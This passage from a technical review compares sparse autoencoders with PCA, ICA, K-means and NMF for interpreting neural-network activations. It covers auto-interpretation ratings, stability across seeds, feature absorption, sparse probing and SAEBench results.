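The main results use LPIPS to measure similarity, which compares how another trained network responds to two pictures. LPIPS is a distance, so the index is negative, and values closer to zero mean the pictures are more alike.

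K-means directions had a higher mean index (−0.0159) than the best SAE (−0.0188). K-means also beat individual neurons, PCA, ICA and NMF, and its scores were about the same with 128, 256 or 512 clusters. Klindt and colleagues also found that K-means gave more interpretable directions than single recording sites in the visual cortex of monkeys, but they did not use an SAE on those recordings.

The index has arbitrary units, so it's hard to know whether a person would notice a gap of 0.0029. Klindt and colleagues tested the underlying similarity measure, LPIPS, against an earlier experiment with human participants. The participants saw nine pictures that strongly activated a neuron and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new pictures would also activate it strongly. A program based on LPIPS answered the same questions. Its agreement with people reached an AUC of 0.71 in the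 first two of the four layers tested, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was lower in the later layers, so the researchers compared the methods only in an early layer.

Even there, the human data covered only neurons, and those neurons came from a network trained on a different image collection. Nobody checked whether people also prefer K-means directions to SAE latents.

The SAE was small by later standards and was trained on much less data. Klindt and colleagues trained the basic version, with an L1 penalty, for 200 passes over the same 50,000 activations, whereas each SAE in Gemma Scope was trained on at least 4 billion tokens. Klindt and colleagues tried different widths and penalties, and their best result was −0.0188.

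The index may also favour K-means by design, because it measures how similar whole pictures are, and K-means groups pictures whose whole activations are similar. A component that correctly isolated one property, such as stripes, could have a zebra, a shirt and a flag among its top pictures and score badly because they differ in everything else. In two of their additional analyses, Klindt and colleagues measured the activity of a K-means direction by distance to the centroid instead of by dot product. This strengthens the advantage, because activations close to the same centroid must also be close to one another.

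### Fitting ICA to language-model activations

Liu and Han found two reasons why standard ICA software often fails on language models. A few tokens have extremely long activation vectors, which distort the whitening step. A few components also keep changing long after the rest have settled, and the usual stopping rule rejects the whole fit unless every component settles.

Their procedure, ICA Lens, addresses these problems with three changes:

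1. It scales every activation to length 1 before whitening. This discards any information carried by the length.
2. If a fit fails the strict rule, it accepts the fit as long as 95% of the components have settled, and marks the others as unstable.
3. If a layer still fails, it refits with half as many components and repeats this if necessary, down to a minimum of 16.

For GPT-2 Small, with a million activations per layer, the first two changes had the following effects on the number of layers accepted, out of 12:

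| Activations | Every component must settle | 95% of components must settle |
|---|---|---|
| Unscaled | 2 | 6 |
| Scaled to length 1 | 8 | 10 |

The standard procedure, with unscaled activations and the strict rule, did not converge more often with more data: it converged for 7 layers on 100,000 activations but for only 2 on a million. Poor convergence may therefore have hurt Cunningham and colleagues' ICA results more than the smaller amount of data did, although they studied a different model from Liu and Han. Liu and Han rated their components by hand, so it is still unknown how a better fit would have scored on Cunningham and colleagues' auto-interpretation test.

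### A human audit of ICA components

Liu and Han randomly chose 50 components from each of three language models. For each component, an expert looked at the strongest examples, proposed a label and tested it on new sentences that should activate the component and similar ones that shouldn't. For example, for a GPT-2 component labelled "gaming language", advice about when to fight a dragon in a video game scored 21.5, while a similarly structured sentence about when to leave before dinner scored 0.2. ICA weights can be positive or negative, so the expert labelled only the side of each component with the strongest example.

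| Model | High confidence | Medium | Low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 44 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 43 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 40 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

A second expert then checked the 127 high-confidence labels by writing new paired sentences of this kind, and judged 121 of the labels supported and the other 6 partly supported.

Of the 150 randomly sampled components, 121 (81%) had a label that passed both stages. This is strong evidence that most ICA components have a describable pattern, and testing labels on paired sentences is stricter than reading top examples. But the second expert saw each label before testing it, which makes agreement more likely. The sample also included only components that had converged, and the study did not compare them with random directions or PCA.

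Some of the labels also changed considerably. One went from "Scientific research, citation" to the full stop at the end of a title in a list of references. Someone relying on the first label would have expected the component to respond to scientific text in general.

Liu and Han measured how many tokens of preceding text it takes to reproduce a component's activation. Seven of the eight components without a clear label needed more than four tokens on average, whereas many of the clearly labelled ones needed only the token itself. Across all three models, components with a more strongly non-Gaussian distribution tended to need less context, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. This may help explain why Cunningham and colleagues found slightly higher auto-interpretation scores for components with high kurtosis. Components that respond to particular words or characters seem to get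 better ratings, since a few examples are enough to show the pattern.

The audit did not include SAE latents, so it can't show whether ICA components are easier or harder to interpret than SAE latents. Liu and Han only found the closest SAE direction to each ICA component. Among the audited components, the median cosine similarity to that direction was between 0.42 and 0.44 in each model, which is too low to assume that a label for one also fits the other.

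Liu and Han also checked a few public labels for SAE latents, often written by language models. One Gemma latent was labelled "positive affirmations and encouragement", while the nearest ICA component seemed to track stories centred on women. The latent's activation was 99.5 on a sentence about a woman and her interests, 77 on the same sentence about a man, and 41 on a sentence about a man who likes cars, football and video games. Liu and Han conclude that gender describes the latent better than encouragement does. But changing only the gender lowered the activation by less than a quarter, so their label is probably incomplete too.

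### PCA, K-means and semi-NMF in a captioning model

Parekh and colleagues compared PCA, K-means and semi-NMF on their captioning model, with 20 components for each word, but did not include an SAE. They described each component by passing its direction through the model's output layer and collecting the most probable words. For each new picture, they used CLIPScore, an automatic metric, to measure how well the most active component's words fit the picture.

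They also measured what share of a component's words appeared in the descriptions of other components, because 20 components with the same description would be of little use. The averages for 30 additional nouns were:

| Source of the words | Match with the picture | Words shared between components |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.516 | not applicable |
| PCA | 0.547 | 5% |
| K-means | 0.637 | 45% |
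| Semi-NMF | 0.631 | 16% |
| The longest activations, used as components | 0.626 | 44% |
| Human captions | 0.763 | not applicable |

Parekh and colleagues prefer semi-NMF because it combines a good match with little repetition. They tested eight words separately and found a statistically significant difference in match between semi-NMF and K-means for only two, with each method doing better on one. The case for semi-NMF over K-means therefore depends on its lower repetition.

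How well the words match the picture is a weak test of a decomposition, because using the longest activations as components, with no learning, did almost as well as K-means. Both methods produce components that resemble complete activations for the word, so the output layer probably returns words that fit almost any picture of a dog. PCA subtracts this shared part. Its score may also be too low because Parekh and colleagues chose the most active component by the size of its weight, ignoring the sign, but always took the words from the positive side. When the weight is negative, those words describe the wrong side of the component.

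### How far the scores depend on the procedure

Auto-interpretation scores depend on many choices unrelated to the dictionary. Van der Ben and colleagues varied four of them: the collection of texts, the random sample of examples, the model that writes the description and the wording of the description. They tested SAEs on two language models, with about 250 latents per experiment. Together, the four choices caused more variation in the scores than the type of SAE did, for every version of the score and both models. For simulation scores on the smaller model, the sample of examples alone accounted for 59% of the variance and the type of SAE for less than 7%.

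Scores for individual latents were especially unreliable. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten highest-scoring latents from one random sample overlapped with the ten from another about as much as expected by chance, or less. Detection was the most stable score overall. Fuzzing scores changed substantially even when only the wording of the description changed.

Averages over many latents are steadier. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* repeated the SAEBench score five times on one SAE and obtained a mean of 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004. With that much noise, a difference of 0.016 between two SAEs would be large enough to trust, but only if the rest of the procedure stays fixed. When van der Ben and colleagues changed the text collection, the average simulation score for the same SAE ranged from 0.57 to 0.71.

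Neither study included PCA, ICA or K-means, but the results affect how far to trust comparisons with those methods. Cunningham and colleagues used one procedure for all methods and averaged scores across 150 components per method, so the large gaps they found in the early layers are unlikely to be noise, though the small gaps in later layers are less certain. It would be unsafe to compare an SAE score from one paper with an ICA score from another, or to choose a few features to study because they had the highest scores.

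### What ratings miss

A component can look clear in its top examples but respond to other things at lower strength. Cunningham and colleagues describe a single coordinate of the residual stream where many of the highest activations fall on apostrophes, but apostrophes explain very little of the middle and lower range. Someone who saw only the top examples could reasonably label it an apostrophe detector.

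Parekh and colleagues tested four of their semi-NMF components for "dog" more thoroughly. They labelled 160 new pictures by hand and checked all those on which a component reached at least half its maximum activation. The component for hot dogs was correct every time, the one for black dogs 93% of the time, the one for brown or orange dogs 76% of the time, and the one for bulldogs half the time. The bulldog component also responded to toy dogs, which had already appeared among its top examples. The component for brown or orange dogs also responded to dark dogs, although nothing in its top examples suggested that it would.

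Descriptions can also be too broad. One SAE latent in Pythia-70M responds only to apostrophes, but not to all of them. Other latents respond to apostrophes in words like "I'll" or "don't". With only ten short test fragments, the description "apostrophes" could score well because none of the fragments happens to contain an apostrophe that the latent ignores. The paired sentences in the audit of ICA components can reveal such errors, but only if someone thinks of the right counterexample.

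The average rating also depends on which components are rated. Cunningham and colleagues skip any component that is active in fewer than 20 of the 50,000 fragments, so their average leaves out rare latents, which a wide SAE is supposed to add. The average also does not show how much of the network's activity the components cover, so a dictionary could get an excellent average by finding a few obvious features and missing everything else. In that study, the smallest SAEs scored as well as the larger ones but reconstructed the activations less accurately.

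Ratings based only on inputs can't show that the network uses a component. Klindt and colleagues found that K-means directions were more interpretable than neurons even in an untrained network, which hasn't learned to use anything. Such ratings can also underrate a component that the network does use. Cunningham and colleagues found a latent in the last layer of Pythia-70M whose direction points almost entirely towards closing brackets in the model's output. It activates on varied inputs, including dates, acronyms and phrases inside brackets, so its purpose is much easier to recognise from what it makes the model write next.

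## Reconstruction, sparsity and stability

Reconstruction error, sparsity and stability depend only on the activations, the components and the codes, so researchers can measure them without labels, raters or known features. This avoids much of the noise in interpretability ratings. But a dictionary can do well on all three measures and still contain few features that the network uses.

### PCA, K-means and NMF before wide SAEs

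In 2023, Fel and colleagues fitted PCA, K-means and NMF to the second-to-last layer of three image classifiers. They used 16,000 images for each of ten classes and fitted a separate dictionary to each class. Besides error and sparsity, they measured:

- instability: how much the components differ between subsets of 1,000 images
- distribution gap: how far the distribution of the reconstructions is from that of the real activations
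- distance to data: how far a reconstruction is from the nearest real activation

For the classifier ResNet50, the averages over the ten classes were as follows. Lower is better, except for the share of zero weights.

| Method | Relative error | Zero weights | Instability | Distribution gap | Distance to data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0% | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 95% | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
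| NMF | 0.57 | 44% | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

K-means uses one component per activation, so codes with 95% zeros mean each dictionary had 20 components. Its reconstructions are centroids, so they stay close to real activations but reduce a varied class to 20 points. PCA has the lowest error, as theory guarantees, but it can produce negative values, which never occur in activations after a ReLU.

NMF fell between PCA and K-means on error, sparsity and stability in all three networks. Fel and colleagues preferred it for this balance and because people in earlier studies had found its concepts easy to interpret. The results support NMF as a compromise, but it was clearly best only on the distribution gap in EfficientNetV2. K-means was the most stable, so it would have been the better choice if stability mattered most.

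The 2023 framework included sparse autoencoders, but its comparison reported no scores for them. The paper's only autoencoder, which supplied example pictures for the class "rabbit", had ten components for 2,048-dimensional activations, so it was not overcomplete.

PCA may have scored poorly on stability because components that explain nearly equal shares of the variance can rotate when the sample changes, as in the three-direction example. The signs of its components are also arbitrary, so if the matching counted a reversed sign as a difference, it exaggerated the instability. PCA makes no random choices, so it would score perfectly in a test that changed only the random seed. The network's individual neurons, which require no fitting, would also score perfectly, so perfect stability is not evidence that components are interpretable.

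K-means and NMF start from random values, so their results can change with the seed as well as with the data. Their good scores here are for about 20 components fitted to pictures of a single class. Finding the same components in two runs is much harder when there are thousands of them, fitted to all classes together.

### Matching two dictionaries

The order of the components in a dictionary is arbitrary, so a comparison first has to establish which components correspond. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, did this in three steps:

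1. Scale all components to length 1 and compute the cosine similarity between every component in one dictionary and every component in the other.
2. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, using a standard method called the Hungarian algorithm. Reversing the sign of a component is allowed.
3. Average the similarities of the pairs.

Suppose component A has a similarity of 0.9 with C and 0.8 with D, while B has a similarity of 0.8 with C and 0.1 with D. Matching the most similar pair first, A with C, leaves B with D and gives an average similarity of 0.5. The Hungarian algorithm instead pairs A with D and B with C, for an average of 0.8.

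An average stability of 0.5 could mean either that half the components are identical and the rest unrelated, or that every component has turned by 60 degrees.

### SAEs against semi-NMF and convex NMF

Fel and colleagues measured stability on four image models, running each setting four times and changing only the random seed. They left out PCA because its codes aren't sparse, K-means because its sparsity is fixed, and plain NMF because it can't handle negative activations. They instead used semi-NMF and convex NMF, which requires each component to be a mixture of the activations.

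The table shows results for the image model DINOv2, with 2,000 components and 90% of the weights at zero. The distance column is one minus the average cosine similarity between a component and the nearest real activation. RA-SAE is an SAE modified to be more stable.

| Method | Explained variance | Stability | Distance to nearest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic SAE (L1 penalty) | 84% | 0.710 | 0.45 |
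| TopK SAE | 90% | 0.542 | 0.55 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 90% | 0.539 | 0.55 |
| Semi-NMF | 67% | 0.925 | 0.43 |
| Convex NMF | 55% | 0.933 | 0.09 |
| RA-SAE | 89% | 0.927 | 0.06 |

Standard SAEs reconstructed the activations much better than semi-NMF and convex NMF but were far less stable. The same trade-off appeared in the other models and when the researchers changed 5% or 10% of the data instead of the seed. Part of the gap in reconstruction may come from the L1 penalty used to make the two NMF methods sparse, since it shrinks the weights. However, the basic SAE also has an L1 penalty and still explained 84% of the variance.

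In each of the three stable dictionaries, a single direction accounts for 15% to 19% of the components' total squared length, compared with less than 1% for TopK. Fel and colleagues regard this as a sign of useful structure, but it also makes a high stability score easier to get. Pairing the components of two such dictionaries at random could give an average similarity of almost 0.2. This is far too little to explain scores above 0.9, but when components point in similar directions, the matching algorithm also has more close candidates to choose from.

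### Components made from real activations

The modified SAEs keep the usual encoder but restrict the decoder. In an archetypal SAE (A-SAE), every component must be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the data.

A small example shows how this can make a dictionary stable. Suppose the activations are (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3), and a TopK SAE has two latents that may both be active, so sparsity plays no role. One run might return components along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another along (2, −1) and (−1, 2). Both pairs reproduce all three activations exactly with non-negative codes, as do infinitely many others. In an A-SAE, the components must lie on the line segment from (3, 1) to (1, 3), and only its two end points can reproduce all the data. Every run that reaches zero error therefore returns the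 same pair.

Learning a weight for each of hundreds of millions of activations is impractical, so Fel and colleagues reduced the data to 32,000 K-means centroids and built each component as a mixture of those. Centroids are averages, so they miss the extremes. If K-means merged (3, 1) and (2, 2) into (2.5, 1.5), no mixture of centroids could reproduce (3, 1) exactly. The relaxed version, RA-SAE, compensates by adding a small learned shift to each component. On DINOv2 it explained almost as much variance as the TopK SAE, while stability rose from 0.54 to 0.93.

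It is less clear that the convex hull caused this improvement. In the example, all the activations lie on the same side of the origin. Subtracting the mean shifts the activations so that the origin lies inside their hull, and a short enough component in the hull can then point in any direction the data spans. Fel and colleagues standardised their activations, which normally includes subtracting the mean. If it did here, the hull limited the length of the components but not their direction.

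Another possible cause is the starting point. In the published code, each component starts as one of the centroids, so two runs with the same centroids start from the same dictionary, whereas standard SAEs usually start from random directions. The accompanying theorem doesn't settle the matter, because even for identical data, its bound on the difference between two dictionaries is at least as large as the greatest difference the hull allows. Semi-NMF also shows that components can be stable without being close to the data. Its components were about as far from real activations as those of the basic SAE, yet its stability was 0.925.

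Two further tests suggest that the modified components are better in ways other than stability. In one, the researchers compared an image classifier's own weights for each class with the closest component. These weights are directions the network certainly uses, because it computes the class scores from them. In the image model ConvNeXt, the average similarity was 0.17 for a TopK SAE with 32,000 components and 0.56 for an RA-SAE of the same width with the loosest relaxation. With only 512 components, the TopK SAE's similarity was the same but the RA-SAE's was 0.12, so the RA-SAE's advantage depended on width.

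The other test used collages of four objects, drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and dictionaries with one component per object. The score was how accurately the best single component detected whether a given object was present. Across models, K-means scored 76–77%, PCA 80–83%, ICA 81–84%, TopK SAEs 81–83%, semi-NMF 83–84% and A-SAEs 95–96%. These percentages look high partly because always answering "absent" would be right 56% to 80% of the time. At equal width, standard SAEs had no clear advantage over the classical methods, and semi-NMF beat all three standard SAE types in every model.

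### Different seeds in language models

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) ran a similar test on language models. They trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only the SAEs' random starting weights differed.

The researchers matched the encoder directions and the decoder directions separately. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of the latents met this condition. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on the larger model Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%.

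Most similarities were either high or low, so instability in these models means that some latents reappear almost unchanged while others have no close counterpart.

Overlap between runs fell when the SAE was wider or had more active latents per token, and rose with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity, which agrees with the results for DINOv2. Earlier studies found that runs on GPT-2 shared more than 90% of their latents, but they used smaller L1 SAEs. Newer designs and greater width improve reconstruction, but both seem to make the dictionary less reproducible.

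Training on more data also makes the dictionary more stable. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai et al., 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of the latents closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction was already near the reference level at 5 million, so a researcher who stopped training when the error levelled off would stop long before the dictionary had stabilized.

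Public SAEs can look more stable than they are. Gemma Scope's developers told Paulo and Belrose that they used the same random seed for every SAE in the collection. Some of the agreement between SAEs trained on neighbouring layers may therefore come from their shared initialization.

None of these language-model studies ran PCA, K-means or NMF, so they don't show that a classical dictionary of 32,768 components would be more stable.

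### What the unstable latents may be

A latent that appears in only one run may still represent something real. Paulo and Belrose measured how interpretable the latents were with the detection version of auto-interpretation. Shared latents scored better on average, but many unshared ones also scored well. One unshared latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1, although the latent paired with it in the other SAE was almost unrelated.

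Runs may differ because the network has more features than the SAE has latents, so each run finds a different selection. If every feature were equally easy to find, an overlap of 42% between two runs would imply that the chance of eight further runs all missing a given latent is 0.58 to the eighth power, or about 1%. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs and found that about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the others, so some latents must be much easier to find again than others. The rarest latents were also the least likely to be shared, which would fit either many rare but real features or directions fitted to too few examples.

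Another explanation is that different runs divide the same subspace in different ways. Ghosh and colleagues describe work by Gerasimov and colleagues in which latents that changed with the seed contributed little to reconstruction or prediction. These latents clustered in low-dimensional subspaces that recurred between runs. For example, two SAEs may use different directions to describe the same circle of weekdays, and both descriptions may be accurate. In that case, the subspace is a better unit to report than the individual latents.

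Agreement between runs doesn't prove correctness either, because two runs can contain the same error. One well-documented error in SAEs results directly from training them for sparsity.

### Feature splitting and absorption

When an SAE gets wider, several specific latents often replace a general one, which researchers call feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a Gemma Scope SAE with separate latents for tokens that start with a capital L and a lower-case l, instead of one latent for both. These latents are more specific but still easy to describe.

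K-means clusters also split into smaller ones as the number of clusters grows, whereas a wider PCA dictionary contains all the components of a narrower one unchanged.

Absorption is harder to notice. Another Gemma Scope SAE has a latent that seems to detect tokens starting with S, but it doesn't activate on the word "short". A latent specific to "short" activates instead, and its direction includes a small part of the "starts with S" direction. That part is about a fifth as large as in the main latent, but the "short" latent activates about five times as strongly, so the contribution is roughly the same. Deleting the "short" latent sharply reduced the model's tendency to give the right first letter, but deleting it had no significant effect after Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" part from its direction.

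The cause is the same as for "animal" and "dog" earlier. Every occurrence of "short" starts with S, so one latent can represent both features with a lower sparsity penalty than two. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this effect with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and an SAE with four latents. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature occurred only together with a second, more general one, the latent for the general feature stopped activating when both were present, and the latent for the specific feature pointed along the sum of both directions. This happened even though there was no superposition and the SAE had the right width.

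Every language-model SAE tested showed absorption, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. The count is probably too low, because it leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or where the main latent still activates weakly. Absorption is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a latent as a detector. The examples that activate the latent all fit its label, so only a search for examples where it should have activated but didn't would reveal the problem.

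Absorption doesn't explain why runs differ. Paulo and Belrose point out that absorption increases with longer training and fewer active latents, but both changes make runs agree more. Adjusting an SAE for stability can therefore make absorption worse.

Chanin and colleagues tested only SAEs, but the other methods' constraints give some idea of how they would handle nested features. PCA has no sparsity penalty to favor merging these features, although its perpendicular components cause other errors. K-means can't represent them separately because it gives each activation only one component.

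### No canonical set of units

Some researchers had hoped that a wide enough SAE would find the definitive list of a network's features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a list of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no feature on the list can be broken down into others. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, they tested completeness and atomicity on SAEs of different widths.

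SAE stitching tests completeness by inserting latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. A latent that lowers the reconstruction error adds information the smaller SAE lacked, while one that raises it duplicates something already there. On GPT-2 Small, latents with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller SAE tended to reduce the error. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close match in an SAE half as wide. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and on tokens where it was active, the smaller SAE's reconstructions were considerably worse than usual.

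Widening the SAE further kept reducing the error, with no obvious end point. From 768 to 98,304 latents, the squared error fell by 58%, while the average number of active latents stayed between 35 and 44. But many of the additional latents weren't new features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. An SAE with nine latents can instead use one for each combination, such as "blue square", which is sparser but hides that colour and shape are separate.

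To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of the first. The meta-SAE represented each direction using about 4 of its 2,304 components. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into components for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. As a check, they gave a language model descriptions of a latent's components and asked it to pick the matching latent from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

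The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. By a rough estimate, four directions chosen from a random dictionary of the same size would explain less than 10%, so the latents share structure. The remaining 45% might include whatever is specific to Einstein. The decomposition doesn't show that the network processes Einstein as a combination of these parts, because the meta-SAE was trained only on the SAE's decoder directions, not on the network's computation.

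Leask and colleagues studied only two language models, and none of their SAEs were as wide as the largest ones trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. They are unsure whether canonical units exist, and recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task. Even a unique set of features would not necessarily be interpretable. PCA returns essentially one answer for a given set of activations, but its components scored well below SAE latents in the early layers in Cunningham and colleagues' interpretability ratings.

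## Predicting labelled concepts from a few components

A dictionary can reconstruct data well and be stable, yet have no component for a concept someone cares about, such as a topic, a language or a profession. Where people have already labelled texts or users by that concept, researchers can check for one by testing how well a few components predict the labels.

### How sparse probing works

AG News is a collection of news articles sorted by subject, and one of the subjects is "World". To test whether a dictionary has components for world news, sparse probing proceeds as follows:

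1. Treat the "World" articles as positive examples and articles on other subjects as negative ones.
2. Run the language model on each article and compute the code for every token at one layer.
3. Average the codes over the tokens, so that each article has one number per component.
4. For each component, compare the mean over the positive training articles with the mean over the negative ones, and keep the k components with the largest difference.
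5. Train a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on these k numbers and measure its accuracy on new articles.

A high score at small k, where k is the number of components used for prediction, means that the dictionary concentrates the concept in a few components. The value of k matters because the concept can usually be predicted from the full activation or from a full set of PCA components.

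A high score doesn't show that the network uses the components. The classifier is separate from the network, so a component can predict "World" without affecting the network's output. The component may also not represent the concept, since one that responds to the names of capital cities would probably predict "World" well.

The ranking in step 4 also depends on scale. Suppose component A averages 10 on "World" articles and 8 on the others but varies widely within both groups, while component B is always 1 on "World" articles and 0 on the others. A ranks first, although B separates the two groups perfectly. This is more of a problem for PCA, whose components differ greatly in variance, than for ICA, which gives every component a variance of 1 on the data used for fitting.

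### SAEBench and its PCA baseline

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, combined sparse probing with seven other tests:

| What they measure | Tests |
|---|---|
| Concept detection | sparse probing; absorption |
| Interpretability | auto-interpretation score |
| Reconstruction | how well the model still predicts the next token when reconstructions replace its activations |
| Separation of concepts | changing one attribute of an entity but not others (RAVEL); removing dangerous knowledge; removing a misleading cue, such as gender, from a classifier of professions; Targeted Probe Perturbation |

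The tests covered more than 200 SAEs of seven types, each with about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. The sparse-probing part has 35 yes-or-no tasks on professions in biographies, product reviews, human languages, programming languages and news subjects. Each task has 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts, and each probe uses k latents, where k is 1, 2 or 5.

The PCA baseline keeps every component of a PCA fitted to 200 million activations. Its L0 is therefore about equal to the dimension of the activations (2,304 for Gemma 2 2B), which makes it hard to compare with SAEs on most tests. This matters less in sparse probing, because the classifier uses only k components whatever the method.

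At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, probing individual coordinates of the activation gave an accuracy of 0.65, and every SAE did significantly better. The SAEs also beat PCA, and their lead grew substantially as k rose from 1 to 5. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that SAEs may be especially good at capturing concepts that need several latents. For example, a concept like world news might have separate latents that respond to elections, wars and trade talks.

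Part of the gap may come from how the baseline handles PCA. The PCA components keep their natural scale, so the ranking tends to favour those with high variance. They are also signed, so a component that is strongly positive on some tokens and strongly negative on others can average to zero over a whole text. SAE latents are never negative, so their values can't cancel in this way.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* gives typical accuracies for SAEs on a similar probing test:

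| SAE | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 16,000 latents | 76.3% | 78.2% | 80.6% |
| GPT-2 Small, 32,000 latents | 69.0% | 70.4% | 72.4% |

Repeating the test with other random seeds changed these numbers by only about 0.1 percentage points. Using the best five latents instead of one added three to four points, so a single latent captured most of what the five could predict.

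Sparse probing was less useful for choosing between types of SAE, because their scores fell within a narrow range. Among the SAEs with 65,000 latents, the basic ReLU type with an L0 above 200 scored best at k = 1. That type also had the worst reconstruction, so better reconstruction doesn't necessarily produce better detectors.

### ICA on the same tests

Liu and Han ran the sparse-probing test on ICA, PCA and public SAEs, using two layers each of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. They also included ITDA, a sparse-coding method that needs little training. They split both ICA and PCA components into non-negative halves so that positive and negative values could not cancel out when averaged over tokens, which made their PCA baseline fairer than SAEBench's.

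ICA was competitive with the public SAEs on all three models and consistently better than PCA and ITDA. PCA and ICA have the same limit on width, so width can't explain why ICA did better than PCA. Liu and Han conclude that looking for non-Gaussian directions is more useful than looking for high-variance ones. Differences in the scale of the components may also have contributed, if Liu and Han's PCA components kept their natural variance.

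The result also limits how much of the SAEs' success can come from having many latents. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Liu and Han found that Matryoshka SAEs restricted to their first latents scored below ICA. Ordinary SAEs scored only slightly above ICA, even though they have several times as many candidates from which to pick the best k components.

### Removing components and probing again

Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) tests whether a dictionary keeps different concepts in different components. It first trains one classifier on the activations for each class, such as accountants, architects and dentists in a collection of biographies. It then sets the components most relevant to one class to zero and measures the accuracy of all the classifiers again. The score is the average drop in accuracy for the targeted class minus the average drop for the others. If removing the "accountant" components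 lowers the accountant classifier's accuracy by 20 percentage points and that of the others by 3 points on average, the score for that class is 0.17.

Liu and Han found that ICA scored higher than public SAEs on all three models when they removed a small or medium number of components. Accuracy on the targeted class fell quickly, while side effects on other classes stayed comparatively small. When they removed many components, the SAEs scored as well as ICA and sometimes better.

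Liu and Han attribute the reversal to dictionary size. ICA on Gemma 2 2B has at most 2,304 components, or 4,608 halves, so removing 100 halves takes away at least 2% of the dictionary, compared with 0.6% when 100 latents are removed from an SAE with 16,384. Feature splitting may explain ICA's early lead. If an SAE spreads information about a profession across many latents, removing a few of them leaves much of that information in place.

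The density of the codes may matter too. Karvonen and colleagues were surprised that SAEs did best on TPP with an L0 above 400, well above the usual range. They suspect that very sparse codes force several concepts into one latent. If so, dense codes have an advantage for this kind of editing, though they are harder to read. ICA's codes are even denser than those of these SAEs.

TPP measures which concepts the classifiers can still detect in the altered activation. It is weaker evidence of causal effect than steering because it doesn't measure how the alteration affects the language model. Liu and Han did not test PCA with TPP. They advise against relying on TPP alone, because an audit of SAEBench found that TPP scores are sensitive to the settings.

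### Finding shoppers from a description

The classifiers in these tests learn from labelled examples. Kozaczuk and colleagues tried the harder task of finding users in real data who fit a description, without labelled examples. A language model first named each component based on the users with the highest weights on it. A second model then rated how relevant each name was to a query such as "coffee enthusiast", and the method ranked users by their weights on the relevant components.

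The first dataset contains 1.8 million purchases by 5,027 people in the United States. Kozaczuk and colleagues counted each person's purchases by product category in six-month periods and compressed the counts to 128 numbers. They set the same L0 for all methods. The SAE and K-means encoding had 512 components each, while FastICA and PCA were limited to 128.

Six tasks used earlier purchases to predict who would later buy products such as pet supplies or baby items. Two others were to find people who reported having a baby or moving home. In the table, lift is the number of correct users at the top of the ranking divided by the number expected in a random selection of the same size. AUC is the chance that a correct user ranks above an incorrect one, and coverage is the share of correct users with a score above zero.

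| Method | Purchases: lift | AUC | Coverage | Life events: lift | AUC | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 1.93 | 0.705 | 74% | 5.30 | 0.715 | 88% |
| FastICA | 1.86 | 0.695 | 77% | 4.75 | 0.713 | 93% |
| K-means encoding | 1.85 | 0.680 | 61% | 4.29 | 0.676 | 74% |
| Text similarity, no decomposition | 1.39 | 0.633 | 100% | 2.13 | 0.636 | 100% |

The SAE was significantly better than K-means on every measure. It also beat FastICA on most of them, but FastICA had higher coverage and tied on AUC for life events. PCA's lift on purchases was only 1.28, lower than that of the text comparison.

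The SAE's lead over FastICA is small in practice, and some of its advantage over both FastICA and K-means depends on which model names the components. When Kozaczuk and colleagues repeated one run with Llama 3.3 70B as the naming model instead of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the SAE still had the highest average lift, but its lead over FastICA on life events shrank from 0.32 to about 0.03. Repeating the relevance ratings alone could change lift on these tasks by up to 0.09. The SAE's lead over K-means in AUC on purchases fell from 0.031 to less than 0.01.

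### Finding film fans

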